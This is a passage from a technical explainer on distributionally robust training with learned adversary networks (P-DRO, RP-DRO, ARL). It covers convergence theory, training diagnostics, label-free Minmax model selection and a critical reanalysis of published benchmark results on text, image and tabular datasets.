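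The theory covers linear models and very wide fully connected networks trained without early stopping, and real training runs end well before the limit. This may be why group DRO was 17 points ahead of ERM on Waterbirds under standard settings, although both had fitted the training set. The title's claim is also too strong for the small benchmarks. In experiments by Setlur and colleagues, class balancing, which is a fixed reweighting, beat ERM by about 15 points on Waterbirds. Zhai and colleagues accept that early stopping helps on easy tasks, but they cite two large benchmark studies in which robust methods gave no significant gain on realistic shifts, even with early stopping.

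### What the convergence theorems cover

Michel and colleagues noted in 2021 that simultaneous gradient steps aren't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium for P-DRO, and that an equilibrium may not exist. The theorems for the newer methods GAS-DRO and Generative DRO avoid this difficulty by assuming that the adversary solves its problem exactly at every round, and the 2025 analysis of flexible sample queries avoids it by assuming that the learner's loss is convex.

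Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove convergence with neural networks on both sides. They use the idea of *hidden convexity*. The game isn't convex in the learner's parameters or concave in the adversary's, but it can be convex and concave in the two networks' outputs. Their objective has the form

$$I_1(F)+I_2(F,G)-I_3(G),$$

where $F$ and $G$ are the outputs of the learner and the adversary on the training examples. $I_1$ and $I_3$ are strongly convex, which gives each player damping like that of the $y^2/2$ term. The coupling $I_2$ is *bilinear*, meaning that it is linear in $F$ for fixed $G$ and the other way round, like $xy$.

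This structure helps only if the parameters can move the outputs in every direction. Otherwise a gradient can vanish at a bad solution because no small parameter change moves the outputs in the direction that would improve it. A network meets this condition when the smallest singular value of its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its parameters, is above zero. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that this value stays above zero throughout training if both networks have two layers, random Gaussian starting values of the right size, and enough hidden units. Alternating updates then converge to an equilibrium exponentially fast, with high probability. The number of hidden units has to grow like $n^3/d$ for $n$ examples with $d$ input features.

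Practical training doesn't meet these conditions:

- On Adult, with about 28,000 rows and a hundred columns, $n^3/d$ is about 200 billion hidden units, leaving out constants and logarithms. ARL's learner there had hidden layers of 64 and 32.
- The theorem uses full gradients and a learner step much smaller than the adversary's. If the curvature ratio $\kappa$ is 10 for the adversary, the learner's step is 1/1,800 of the adversary's. RP-DRO uses the same learning rate for both.
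- It covers two-layer networks with smooth activations, whereas the published methods use recurrent networks, ResNet-50 and BERT. The paper's own experiment is a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player controls five numbers, and it tests a related theorem about optimizing inputs.

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis list P-DRO among their examples and say that it fits the framework under suitable regularization, but the fit is loose. A DRO game multiplies the adversary's weight by the learner's loss, and the loss is a nonlinear function of the learner's output, so the coupling isn't bilinear in the two networks' outputs. P-DRO as trained also uses a reversed KL divergence that gives the adversary a different objective from the learner's, so the two networks aren't playing a game over one objective.

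Even if the theorem applied, it would guarantee convergence to the wrong equilibrium for a learned adversary. When the Jacobian has full rank over all the training outputs, the adversary can adjust its output on every example independently, so it can reproduce the KL ball's weights, and at the equilibrium it would. The width that makes convergence provable therefore removes the limit on the adversary that was the reason for training one. In practice, practitioners have to rely on experiments, such as the toy ablation in which P-DRO diverged without a constraint, and on monitoring each run.

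### What to monitor and what to change

Two measures describe how concentrated the adversary's weights are. With weights $w_i$ scaled to sum to 1, the entropy is $H=-\sum_i w_i\log w_i$. It is $\log n$ for uniform weights and 0 when one example has everything, and $\log n-H$ is the KL divergence from uniform. The *effective sample size* is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give as noisy an average. In the batch of four used earlier, RP-DRO's weights have $n_{\text{eff}}\approx1.9$ and ARL's about 3.5. ARL's guarantee that every example keeps half its uniform share doesn't prevent a low value. If its adversary puts all its weight on one example, $n_{\text{eff}}=4n/(n+3)$, which is about 2.3 in a batch of 4 and stays below 4 however large the batch is.

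Both measures should be computed on a fixed set of held-out examples as well as on the training batches, because a batch can look balanced when it happens to contain no member of the subgroup with high weights. The effective sample size can be low even when the adversary is working correctly. An adversary that correctly puts all its weight on a subgroup making up 5% of the data has an effective sample size of 5% of $n$, or about 3 in a batch of 64. The warning level therefore depends on the smallest subgroup worth protecting. RP-DRO's stopping rule rejects adversaries whose divergence on the validation data exceeds $\log 10$, the divergence of weights spread evenly over a tenth of the data.

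| Symptom | Likely cause | First change to try |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy and effective sample size drop to a few examples and stay there | The adversary is singling out examples | Raise $\tau$, or lower the adversary's learning rate |
| Weights stay near uniform while the training loss is still high | The adversary learns too slowly, or the penalty is too strong | Raise the adversary's learning rate, then lower $\tau$ |
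| Weights return to uniform, or stop affecting the learner, as the training loss nears zero | The learner has fitted the training set | Stop earlier, or strengthen the learner's parameter penalty |
| Held-out examples swap between high and low weight from one evaluation to the next | The two networks are circling | Use one adversary step per learner step, lower both learning rates, raise $\tau$ |
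| Average loss and weighted loss both keep rising | The game is diverging | Go back to an earlier checkpoint and restart with a stronger penalty and a smaller adversary step |
| Average loss rises while weighted loss falls | The learner is trading average performance for the worst case | None, unless the loss in average accuracy is too large |

The last two rows are easy to confuse on a plot of the average loss alone. In Sagawa and colleagues' early-stopping runs, group DRO's average accuracy was 1 to 3 points below ERM's, so a modest rise in average loss is normal. Divergence raises it much further. In a balanced two-class problem, an average loss climbing toward $\log2\approx0.69$ means the learner is approaching random guessing.

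The choice of optimizer can also matter. Michel and colleagues trained P-DRO's learner with Adam, which rescales each parameter's step by the size of its recent gradients, but found plain gradient descent more stable for the adversary. RP-DRO used Adam for both networks on text without trouble, so there is no need to start with plain gradient descent for the adversary, but it is worth trying if a run circles or diverges. Extragradient updates are another option if circling persists, though they require computing every gradient twice. They clearly help in the $xy$ game, but the learned-adversary methods described here were developed without them.

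## Choosing the stopping point and settings without subgroup labels

Training with an adversary produces a series of learners, one per evaluation, and someone has to choose among them. In ordinary training, people usually choose the learner with the lowest average error on held-out validation data. When Michel and colleagues used this rule for P-DRO on BiasedSST, worst-group accuracy on the validation data was 0% in all five runs.

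The two neglected subgroups make up only 5% of the validation set, so raising their accuracy from 0% to 50% adds 2.5 points to the average. If the learner loses more than about 2.6 points on the other 95% of the reviews, its average falls, and the rule selects an earlier learner that relies on the prefix. A run is likely to pass through such learners because P-DRO starts out as ERM.

### Scoring each learner against saved adversaries

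P-DRO aims for a low worst-case loss, so the natural validation score is the worst-case loss. Computing it exactly would mean training a new adversary against every saved learner. Michel and colleagues' *Minmax* rule reuses the adversaries that the run has already produced:

1. At each evaluation, save the learner and the adversary. Add the starting adversary $\psi_0$, which gives every example a weight of 1.
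2. Estimate each adversary's KL divergence on the validation set, and discard the adversary if the estimate exceeds a threshold.
3. Compute every learner's weighted validation loss under every remaining adversary, and record the highest.
4. Keep the learner whose highest loss is lowest.

With $w_j$ for the weights from adversary $j$ and $n$ validation examples, the choice is

$$\theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta_i}\ \max_{j}\ \frac1n\sum_{(x,y)} w_j(x,y)\,\ell(x,y;\theta_i).$$

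Each learner is scored against adversaries saved throughout the run, including those that trained against other learners. This matters when the adversary moves from one subgroup to another during training, because some saved copies target each subgroup. Including $\psi_0$ ensures that a learner's score is at least its average loss.

Suppose learner A makes errors on 10% of the validation data overall and on 60% of a subgroup that makes up a tenth of that data. Learner B makes errors on 16% overall and on 20% of the subgroup. One saved adversary puts all its weight on the subgroup.

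| | Error under $\psi_0$ (the average) | Error under the subgroup adversary | Minmax score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner A | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| Learner B | 16% | 20% | 20% |

A is better on average, but Minmax selects B. B can also win under a less extreme adversary. If the adversary spreads its weight evenly within the subgroup and evenly outside it, B wins once the subgroup holds more than about 22% of the weight, roughly twice its share of the data.

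### The KL threshold

Without a filter, a saved adversary that puts nearly all its weight on a few examples could decide the ranking of the learners.

To see what a threshold allows, take an adversary that spreads all its weight evenly over a fraction $\alpha$ of the validation data. The weights average 1, so each example in that fraction has a weight of $1/\alpha$ and every other example has a weight of 0. The estimated divergence is

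$$\frac1n\sum w\log w=\alpha\cdot\frac1\alpha\log\frac1\alpha=\log\frac1\alpha .$$

Michel and colleagues set the threshold at $\log 10\approx2.30$, which allows an adversary that selects 10% of the data or more. Their appendix gives the divergence for a selected fraction $\alpha$ as $\log\alpha$, which would be negative, but their conclusion about 10% subsets is correct.

The 10% figure applies only to adversaries that give the rest of the data no weight. An adversary with all its weight on one of BiasedSST's neglected subgroups, which makes up 2.5% of the data, has a divergence of $\log 40\approx3.69$, so the filter rejects it. An adversary with 75% of its weight on that subgroup and the rest spread evenly over the other examples has a divergence of 2.21 and passes. An adversary with 60% of its weight on 1% of the examples also passes, at 2.09, even if those examples are all labelling errors.

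The estimate also assumes that the weights average 1, but P-DRO's ratios may not do so on validation data. If an adversary gave every example a weight of 2, its estimate would be $2\log2\approx1.39$. It would pass the filter and double every learner's average loss, which could then exceed the losses under adversaries that found high-loss examples. Rescaling each adversary's weights to average 1 before applying the filter prevents this.

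Michel and colleagues tried a range of thresholds with three adversary learning rates, and any value from $\log5$ to $\log20$ seemed to work. Adversaries with higher learning rates were more sensitive to the threshold. Applying the rule requires no subgroup labels, but they used labels to check the threshold, since they compared values by worst-group validation accuracy.

### The greedy version

Minmax as described stores every learner and every adversary. *Greedy-Minmax* keeps only the best learner so far. At each evaluation it compares that learner with the new one under all the adversaries so far and discards the worse one. It can also store just the adversaries' weights on the validation examples, which are enough to compute every score.

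For $T$ evaluations, the full rule stores $T(d_{\text{model}}+d_{\text{adv}})$ numbers and the greedy rule stores $2d_{\text{model}}+Tn$, where $d_{\text{model}}$ and $d_{\text{adv}}$ are the parameter counts of the learner and the adversary. On BiasedSST, the learner has roughly 10 million parameters and the Transformer adversary roughly 35 million, so over 50 evaluations the full rule stores about 2.25 billion numbers. The greedy rule stores about 20 million, plus 43,600 weights for the 872 validation sentences.

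The greedy rule can discard a learner that would have won against a later adversary. Anyone with disk space for 50 learners can avoid this by saving the adversaries' weights and running the full rule at the end, which still cuts storage by more than three quarters.

### How well the rule stops a run

Michel and colleagues compared the stopping rules on the BiasedSST validation data (means and standard deviations over five runs, in percent):

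| Stopping rule | Worst-group validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average error | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Minmax without the KL filter | 25.2 ± 13.0 |
| Minmax with the KL filter | 31.3 ± 10.1 |
| Greedy-Minmax with the KL filter | 32.2 ± 11.2 |
| True subgroup labels | 51.0 ± 5.0 |

The gain over the average rule is clear. The filter's 6-point gain is less certain because the runs vary by 10 points or more. The greedy shortcut caused no measurable loss.

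The gap between Minmax and the last row is probably too large, because the rule with true labels picks the best of 50 learners on the same validation reviews that the table uses to report accuracy. Each neglected subgroup has only about 22 of these reviews, so one review changes its accuracy by 4.5 points, and an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 11 points. Some of the 51% is therefore luck that wouldn't carry over to a test set.

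*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026), a replication of methods against spurious correlations, ran into the same difficulty even with subgroup labels. It selected models by validation accuracy averaged over the true subgroups, but this overestimated test performance and was an unreliable guide because the minority subgroups had so few examples.

### Choosing settings across runs

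To compare two P-DRO runs with different adversary learning rates, temperatures $\tau$ or normalizer windows $k$, Michel and colleagues pool the adversaries from both runs and score both learners against all of them. If each learner faced only its own run's adversaries, a run whose adversary barely moved would get a good score, and in the extreme case the rule would choose ERM, because the run's saved weights would all be close to 1 and its score close to its average loss.

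They started from a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, $\tau=0.01$ and $k=5$, and changed one setting at a time. The figures are again worst-group validation accuracies.

| Setting changed | Greedy-Minmax stopping | Stopping with true subgroup labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7 ± 3.2 | 50.4 ± 5.1 |
| Learning rate $10^{-5}$ | 28.6 ± 12.4 | 45.1 ± 4.5 |
| Learning rate $10^{-3}$ | 25.6 ± 10.3 | 38.7 ± 3.0 |
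| $\tau=0.1$ | 39.7 ± 5.6 | 50.0 ± 5.0 |
| $\tau=0.001$ | 44.7 ± 3.2 | 50.9 ± 5.1 |
| $k=1$ | 42.0 ± 4.5 | 49.6 ± 5.4 |
| $k=10$ | 32.2 ± 11.2 | 51.0 ± 5.0 |

In their later toxicity experiments, Michel and colleagues tuned only the learning rate, the most sensitive setting under either stopping rule. The second column shows that much of the sensitivity comes from the stopping rule. Changing $k$ changes the score of the best available learner by less than 2 points, but it changes the score of the learner that Greedy-Minmax selects by more than 12. With the slowest adversary, the run contained a learner at 45%, but Greedy-Minmax selected learners that averaged 29%.

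The two figures in the last row also match those in the stopping comparison, although the paper gives $k=5$ for that experiment. The comparison probably used $k=10$, where the rule did much worse than at the default. At $k=5$, the gap between the rule and stopping with true labels is about 6 points, compared with 19.

The evidence on choosing settings is weaker. Michel and colleagues compared rules for choosing among the seven configurations. The average rule reached 31.0%, Minmax without the filter 28.6%, Minmax with it 35.7%, and a rule that used true subgroup labels 38.3%, all with standard deviations of 11 to 13 points. The last figure is hard to reconcile with the sweep, where the default configuration got 44.7%, because a rule that uses subgroup labels should do at least as well as always choosing the default. Until that is explained, the comparison gives no firm reason to prefer one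 rule over another for choosing settings.

For RP-DRO, which leaves only the temperature to search over, Michel and colleagues replaced the loss in the Minmax score with the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. They did this because it consistently gave better results in preliminary experiments on BiasedSST. They don't explain why it did, but a likely reason is that the ordinary loss depends heavily on confidence. One wrong answer that gives the correct label a probability of 0.001 adds about as much loss as ten predictions that give it a probability of 0.5. The 0-1 loss also matches accuracy, the metric they report.

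### When the average is good enough

ARL uses no such rule. Lahoti and colleagues chose the batch size and learning rate by five-fold cross-validation on overall AUC. This criterion worked well on their data, and not only for ARL, although it would appear to risk the failure seen on BiasedSST. When they tuned their DRO baseline for overall AUC instead of by its original procedure, the AUC of the worst protected group rose from 0.843 to 0.869 on Adult, from 0.638 to 0.683 on LSAC and from 0.572 to 0.616 on COMPAS.

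Overall AUC is a good guide when the settings that help the average also help the worst group. ARL improved both average and worst-group AUC on Adult and LSAC. BiasedSST was built to be the opposite case. Without subgroup labels it is hard to know which case applies, but a strong shortcut in the data is a warning sign that overall AUC may be a poor guide.

The best tuning criterion also depends on the amount of validation data. *ShakyPrepend* (2026), a study of learning with known subgroups, compared tuning by total loss and by worst-group loss on a problem where the two favour different solutions. With 26,000 training points per run, tuning by either loss worked best for reducing that loss. With 260, tuning by worst-group loss sometimes produced a larger worst-group loss than tuning by total loss, because the worst-group estimate was very noisy.

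Minmax has the same problem in a milder form. The score from an adversary at the threshold may depend on a tenth of the validation data, which is about 87 reviews on BiasedSST. An error rate of 30% on that many reviews has a standard error of about 5 points, so small differences in score are unreliable. Each additional adversary also makes the maximum more likely to reflect noise.

### Subgroups that no adversary found

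The rule's main weakness is that the adversaries used for scoring come from the same training runs as the learners. If no adversary gave a subgroup extra weight, training did not particularly push the learner to improve on it, and the validation score can't reveal the failure. In the earlier example, suppose the subgroup is spread evenly over every pattern the adversary can represent. It then has 10% of the weight under every saved adversary. If errors on the rest of the data are spread just as evenly, A scores 10% and B 16% under each one, so Minmax selects A, as selecting by the average does.

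Saving more checkpoints from the same run doesn't solve this. Adversaries with other architectures, inputs or random starts might, and only their validation weights are needed. Weights can also be chosen without a network. For example, someone who suspects that a learner fails on one recording device or region can add a weighting that raises its share, which requires device or region labels only on the validation data. Adding weightings makes the maximum noisier, so a few chosen for a reason are better than hundreds of arbitrary ones.

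### Other rules that need no subgroup labels

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 replace the adversaries with something simpler. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) tests average, worst-class and worst-group accuracy as selection rules, and uses worst-class accuracy when there are no group labels. This rule detects a classifier that does badly on an entire class. It wouldn't help on BiasedSST, where a classifier that looks only for the prefix gets 95% of the reviews in each class right.

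Another approach estimates the subgroups by clustering. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) adapts models pretrained on many tables. When the true groups are missing, its group-based baselines use worst-group accuracy over estimated groups. One version of its own method chooses the number of clusters without group labels or validation data, and it chose two per class on every dataset. It then assigns each validation example to the nearest cluster within its class. Clusters are easier to inspect than an adversary's weights, but a neglected subgroup remains hidden if it is split between clusters.

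Average accuracy can also work if the validation data are balanced. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports 90.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with a group-labelled validation set, and 89.3% when the method ignores the group labels and selects by mean validation accuracy. The paper limits its conclusion to validation data that are representative of the test data. Waterbirds meets this condition because Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between land and water in both the validation and test sets. A validation set drawn at random from skewed training data doesn't meet this condition.

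Many benchmark comparisons avoid the problem by using group labels for selection. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selects every method's best checkpoint by worst-group accuracy, including for methods designed to work without group labels. The comparison is fair, but the scores reflect what a user with those labels would get. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) instead separates cases with no, partial and complete knowledge of which subgroups matter, and treats the first two as primary. Results from the first case are the most relevant to a user with no subgroup labels, because the gap between stopping rules on BiasedSST was larger than the gap between P-DRO and the KL ball.

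## Judging whether the learned adversary helped

A method's worst-group accuracy can change by tens of percentage points depending on the rule used to select the final model. Two methods are therefore comparable only if they use the same selection rule, and in many published comparisons of learned adversaries they don't.

### What a fair comparison needs

A KL ball reweights the same training data without a second network, so a learned adversary earns its cost only if it beats the ball. ERM and oracle group DRO supply the scale. If all three terms are worst-group accuracies, the share of the gap that a method closes is

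$$\frac{\text{method}-\text{ERM}}{\text{oracle}-\text{ERM}}.$$

The share is 0% for a method that does no better than ERM and 100% for one that matches the oracle. It can exceed 100% because the oracle, group DRO, may do badly when some subgroups are tiny.

Evaluations should include average accuracy alongside worst-group accuracy, since a learner can improve on a small subgroup by getting worse on everyone else. Worst-group accuracy alone does not show this trade-off, and whether it is acceptable depends on the use.

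Every method should also have the same access to subgroup labels, including the labels used to choose the stopping point. The tuning budget is harder to equalize. If each method gets four settings, a method that trains two networks uses up to twice as much computation, enough to try up to eight settings with the KL ball.

The number of runs matters because results vary widely between runs of robust training, with standard deviations of about 9 points common in these experiments. With that much variation, detecting a true difference of 5 points 80% of the time, at the 5% significance level, takes about 50 runs per method. Detecting a difference of 12 points takes about 9 runs per method, but only 5 were used in most of the papers.

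### The datasets

Michel and colleagues tested RP-DRO in 2022 on BiasedSST and three other datasets. One of these, FDCL18, contains about 100,000 tweets labelled hateful (5%), abusive (27%), normal (54%) or spam (14%). An automatic classifier assigned each tweet to one of four dialects of English: White-aligned, African American, Hispanic or other. The four dialects and four labels give 16 subgroups. For the test results, the researchers merged all subgroups with fewer than 100 tweets into one.

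Sap and colleagues, whose earlier work Michel and colleagues cite as their motivation, found that tweets with markers of minority dialects were more likely to be labeled toxic, and that classifiers amplified this correlation. This makes FDCL18 a realistic test, but it also makes the scores harder to interpret. If annotators mislabeled some African American tweets as abusive, a learner raises its accuracy on that subgroup by repeating their mistake. The papers don't report which subgroup had the lowest accuracy, so we can't tell whether a higher score means fewer innocent tweets flagged.

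In Waterbirds, the rare subgroups are birds on the wrong background. In CelebA, the rarest subgroup is blond men, who make up 0.85% of the training images. A fifth dataset, DWMW17, appears only in the 2021 paper on P-DRO. It has about 25,000 tweets labelled hate speech (6%), offensive (76%) or neither (18%). Combining these three labels with the same four varieties of English gives 12 subgroups.

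### The main results

The table gives the mean and standard deviation of worst-group test accuracy, in percent, over five runs. Only the oracle used subgroup labels, and it used them for both training and model selection.

| | BiasedSST | FDCL18 | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.2 ± 1.0 | 19.6 ± 7.0 | 68.3 ± 2.0 | 40.3 ± 2.3 |
| KL ball | 28.1 ± 2.2 | 17.5 ± 6.4 | 72.2 ± 1.0 | 43.3 ± 3.6 |
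| P-DRO | 35.0 ± 9.4 | 30.3 ± 10.1 | not run | not run |
| RP-DRO | 50.7 ± 7.3 | 53.5 ± 1.7 | 73.5 ± 3.0 | 55.8 ± 9.2 |
| Oracle group DRO | 67.7 ± 3.0 | 55.2 ± 4.0 | 85.6 ± 1.0 | 89.2 ± 0.9 |

From these figures we can work out the share of the gap each method closed:

| | BiasedSST | FDCL18 | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL ball | 40% | −6% | 23% | 6% |
| P-DRO | 50% | 30% | not run | not run |
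| RP-DRO | 74% | 95% | 30% | 32% |

RP-DRO had the highest worst-group accuracy of any method without subgroup labels on all four datasets. Its shares have standard errors of about 5 points on the two text datasets and 9 on the image datasets, so the difference between text and images is real, at least for these runs. The 95% on FDCL18 is within one standard error of 100%.

RP-DRO beats the KL ball by many standard errors on BiasedSST and FDCL18. On CelebA it leads by 12.5 points with a standard error of 4.4, which is probably a real difference. On Waterbirds it leads by 1.3 points with a standard error of 1.4, so the experiment detected no difference.

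P-DRO beats the ball by 6.9 points on BiasedSST, with a standard error of 4.3 on the difference. If P-DRO's results are roughly normally distributed, a practitioner who trained each method once would see P-DRO do worse than the ball about a quarter of the time.

Two other balls did no better than the KL ball on most of the data. A $\chi^2$ ball got 4.7% on BiasedSST. CVaR got 24.4% there and 11.2% on FDCL18, where it also lowered average accuracy by 12 points. Michel and colleagues also ran group DRO over pseudo-subgroups from a topic model, which sorts texts automatically by vocabulary. It scored 5.2% on BiasedSST and 16.5% on FDCL18. Fixed groupings made without looking at the learner's errors helped little here, even though the researchers had kept common words such as "so" in the topic model's vocabulary on BiasedSST to give it a chance.

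### What it cost in average accuracy

| | BiasedSST | FDCL18 | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95.1 | 81.6 | 89.2 | 95.9 |
| KL ball | 92.5 | 81.2 | 90.5 | 95.7 |
| P-DRO | 84.2 | 79.9 | not run | not run |
| RP-DRO | 86.6 | 76.6 | 90.2 | 93.1 |
| Oracle group DRO | 77.9 | 72.4 | 89.1 | 92.6 |

The 8.5 points of average accuracy that RP-DRO loses on BiasedSST understate the change. ERM got nearly 100% of the ordinary reviews right (those where the prefix agrees with the label) and almost none of the others. RP-DRO gets about half of the others right, but its averages imply that accuracy on the ordinary reviews fell to about 88%. The KL ball lost only 2.6 points of average accuracy, but it also improved less on the other reviews.

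On FDCL18, RP-DRO and the oracle had nearly the same worst-group score, but average accuracy fell 5 points with RP-DRO and 9 with the oracle, so RP-DRO had the better tradeoff.

On Waterbirds, robust training gives average accuracy as high as ERM's or higher, probably because half the test birds of each kind appear on the wrong background. Sagawa and colleagues reweighted their average to the training proportions and got 97.3% for ERM, while Michel and colleagues report 89.2% without reweighting. An average that counts the neglected images so heavily rises when a method helps them, so it can't show much of a trade-off between robustness and average accuracy.

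### Were the baselines treated equally?

The comparison between RP-DRO and the KL ball was fair in some respects. Michel and colleagues tried four temperatures for RP-DRO and four radii for the KL ball, and used the same learner and learning rate for both. They also adapted the Minmax rule to the KL ball because it worked better than average validation accuracy.

The 2022 paper's text results for ERM, the KL ball, P-DRO and the oracle match the 2021 paper's to the second decimal, standard deviations included, so the researchers evidently copied them. The 2021 paper describes the Minmax stopping rule with the ordinary loss, whereas the 2022 paper uses the 0-1 loss to score RP-DRO's checkpoints. RP-DRO may therefore have had a better stopping rule than the text baselines it beat. But the $\chi^2$ and CVaR balls were new in 2022 and still did badly, so the stopping rule is unlikely to explain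 RP-DRO's whole lead.

The researchers also used BiasedSST as the development set, choosing the 0-1 loss and the stopping rule's KL threshold on it. Results on the other datasets therefore better indicate what a new user should expect.

The ERM baseline raises a further doubt about the BiasedSST result. In the batch-size experiment, ERM scored 33.0% and RP-DRO scored 44.2%. With those scores, RP-DRO would close 32% of the gap to the same oracle, about the share it closed on images, instead of 74%. The 74% therefore seems to depend partly on a bad stopping point for ERM. The FDCL18 result holds up better. Even if subgroup labels are used to select the ERM model, which raises its score to 34.1%, RP-DRO selected without them still closes 92% of the gap.

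### Why text and images may differ

The easily detected prefix in BiasedSST explains part of the success on text, but FDCL18 has no such marker, because dialect is spread across a tweet's vocabulary and spelling. Only 5% of the tweets in FDCL18 are hateful, and a learner trained with ERM tends to neglect such a rare label. The adversary receives the label as input, so it can raise the weight of all hateful tweets without recognizing dialect, much as ARL's adversary did with high earners. If that happened, simple class balancing might have worked just as well, but Michel and colleagues didn't include it as a baseline.

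Batch size offers a second explanation, and one that can be checked by calculation. Because of RP-DRO's batch-level normalization, batches without any member of the neglected subgroup weaken the adversary. The researchers used batches of 64 for text and 32 for images. With subgroup shares of 2.5% on BiasedSST, 1.17% on Waterbirds (waterbirds on land) and 0.85% on CelebA (blond men), the share of batches that contain no member is

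$$0.975^{64}\approx20\%,\qquad 0.9883^{32}\approx69\%,\qquad 0.9915^{32}\approx76\%.$$

So in the image experiments, most batches contained nobody from the rarest subgroup for the adversary to weight. At a batch size of 256, only about 11% of CelebA batches would contain no blond men. Rerunning the image experiments at that size would show how much of the shortfall comes from normalization.

The learners also differ. Both image runs started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Such a network can fit the whole training set, after which the example weights hardly matter. The oracle reached 85.6% and 89.2% with the same network, but it chose its checkpoints by worst-group validation accuracy. RP-DRO had to choose when to stop without group labels, and may have stopped at the wrong time.

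No experiment separates these explanations. Two text datasets and two image datasets are also too few to establish that the method works better on text than on images.

### P-DRO with subgroup labels for validation

Labelling the subgroups of a validation set is much cheaper than labelling a training set, so Michel and colleagues repeated their toxicity experiments with such labels. They used them to choose the stopping point and the settings, and still trained without them. Worst-group test accuracies, in percent:

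| | DWMW17, no labels | DWMW17, validation labels | FDCL18, no labels | FDCL18, validation labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.2 | 53.2 | 19.6 | 34.1 |
| Topic model groups | 45.3 | 52.0 | 16.5 | 34.8 |
| KL ball | 54.1 | 49.4 | 17.5 | 43.1 |
| P-DRO | 69.1 | 63.1 | 30.3 | 47.6 |
| Oracle group DRO | 74.5 | 74.5 | 55.2 | 55.2 |

Using labels for selection improved every method on FDCL18, and it improved the KL ball most, by almost 26 points. P-DRO's lead over the KL ball shrank from 12.7 points to 4.5, with a standard error of 3.7. Training with the KL ball had therefore produced good learners that the label-free rule failed to select. Much of the apparent training advantage of learned adversaries came from selection.

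That still counts in favour of P-DRO for anyone who has no subgroup labels, because the saved adversaries made the selection work. For someone who can label a few hundred validation examples, there is little evidence that P-DRO beats a ball on FDCL18. RP-DRO might do better than either with the same labels, but the 2022 paper reports no such run on FDCL18.

P-DRO's score on DWMW17 fell from 69.1% to 63.1% despite the better information, probably because the validation scores were noisy. About 1,500 tweets in the dataset are hate speech. If a tenth of the data went to validation, about 150 of them would be spread over four dialects, and the rarest combinations of label and dialect would have a handful of tweets each. In a subgroup of ten, a single tweet changes the accuracy by 10 points. The researchers merged small subgroups in the test set, but don't mention doing so in validation.

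On DWMW17, the oracle's average accuracy is 65.8%, below its worst-group accuracy of 74.5%. An average of subgroup accuracies weighted by size can't be lower than the smallest of them. ERM's average of 69.4% is also lower than the 76% a classifier would get by calling every tweet offensive. Perhaps the averages on this dataset aren't weighted by size, or the oracle's two numbers are in the wrong columns. If they were swapped, P-DRO beat the oracle. P-DRO's lead over ERM, about 16 points without labels, is probably large enough to survive any correction. But the share of the gap closed would be meaningless, so it's better to leave DWMW17 out of that calculation.

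### ARL on tabular data

Lahoti and colleagues tested ARL on three smaller datasets, Adult, LSAC and COMPAS, and measured AUC for each of eight groups defined by race and sex, separately and combined. Inverse probability weighting, which unlike ARL uses group labels, weights each combination of group and class label in inverse proportion to its frequency. The table gives the lowest group AUC and the overall AUC, averaged over ten runs. DRO was tuned for overall AUC.

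| | Adult, lowest | Adult, overall | LSAC, lowest | LSAC, overall | COMPAS, lowest | COMPAS, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.867 | 0.898 | 0.790 | 0.813 | 0.674 | 0.748 |
| DRO | 0.869 | 0.899 | 0.683 | 0.709 | 0.616 | 0.699 |
| Inverse probability weighting | 0.877 | 0.897 | 0.784 | 0.799 | 0.678 | 0.727 |
| ARL | 0.881 | 0.907 | 0.798 | 0.823 | 0.658 | 0.743 |

ARL raised the lowest AUC by 1.4 points on Adult and 0.8 on LSAC, but lowered it by 1.6 on COMPAS. The paper's text rounds the gains up to 2 points and 1 point, and reports no notable difference on COMPAS. Unlike RP-DRO, ARL also raised the overall score on two of the three datasets, so there was no tradeoff between the lowest AUC and the overall score.

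On Adult, ERM's lowest group AUC is reported as 0.867, yet no group averages below 0.875 under ERM in the detailed results. The reported figure must be the average of the lowest group AUC in each run. Under ERM, the AUC for Black women, the smallest group, had a standard deviation of 0.024 between runs, while the AUC for white men was steady at 0.879. If the variation is normal, the expected lower of the two is about 0.867, which matches the reported figure. Under ARL, the AUC for Black women rose to 0.942, and the lowest group was white men, whose AUC of 0.881 was almost unchanged. ARL therefore mostly helped women on Adult, raising their AUC from 0.882 to 0.930, and the lowest-group figure poorly reflects this gain.

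Inverse probability weighting, a simpler method, also raised the AUC for Black women. It reached 0.932, most of the way to ARL's 0.942, although it needed group labels and ARL did not.

To make the comparison fair, Lahoti and colleagues gave the baselines extra hidden units to offset the adversary's parameters, and tuned every method's batch size and learning rate in the same way. The DRO baseline is still weak. On LSAC its overall AUC is 10 points below ERM's, even though they tuned it for overall AUC. DRO approaches ERM when its robustness setting is relaxed far enough, so a wide enough search would have found something close to ERM's 0.813. They attribute DRO's collapse on COMPAS to noisy re-arrest records, but offer no such reason for LSAC. ERM is the more informative baseline in this table. There is also no oracle group DRO, so we don't know how much of the gap between ERM and that oracle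 was closed by ARL.

NeurIPS accepted the paper, but its *Meta Review* (2020) called a clear explanation of the failure on COMPAS "of critical importance" because COMPAS had become a standard benchmark. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2020) pointed out that prior records and arrests are known to be racially biased, so it is surprising that an adversary couldn't find race in them. In a footnote to the published version, the researchers reply that the signals are probably present but too weak, and that they did not study this formally.

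### Other researchers' comparisons

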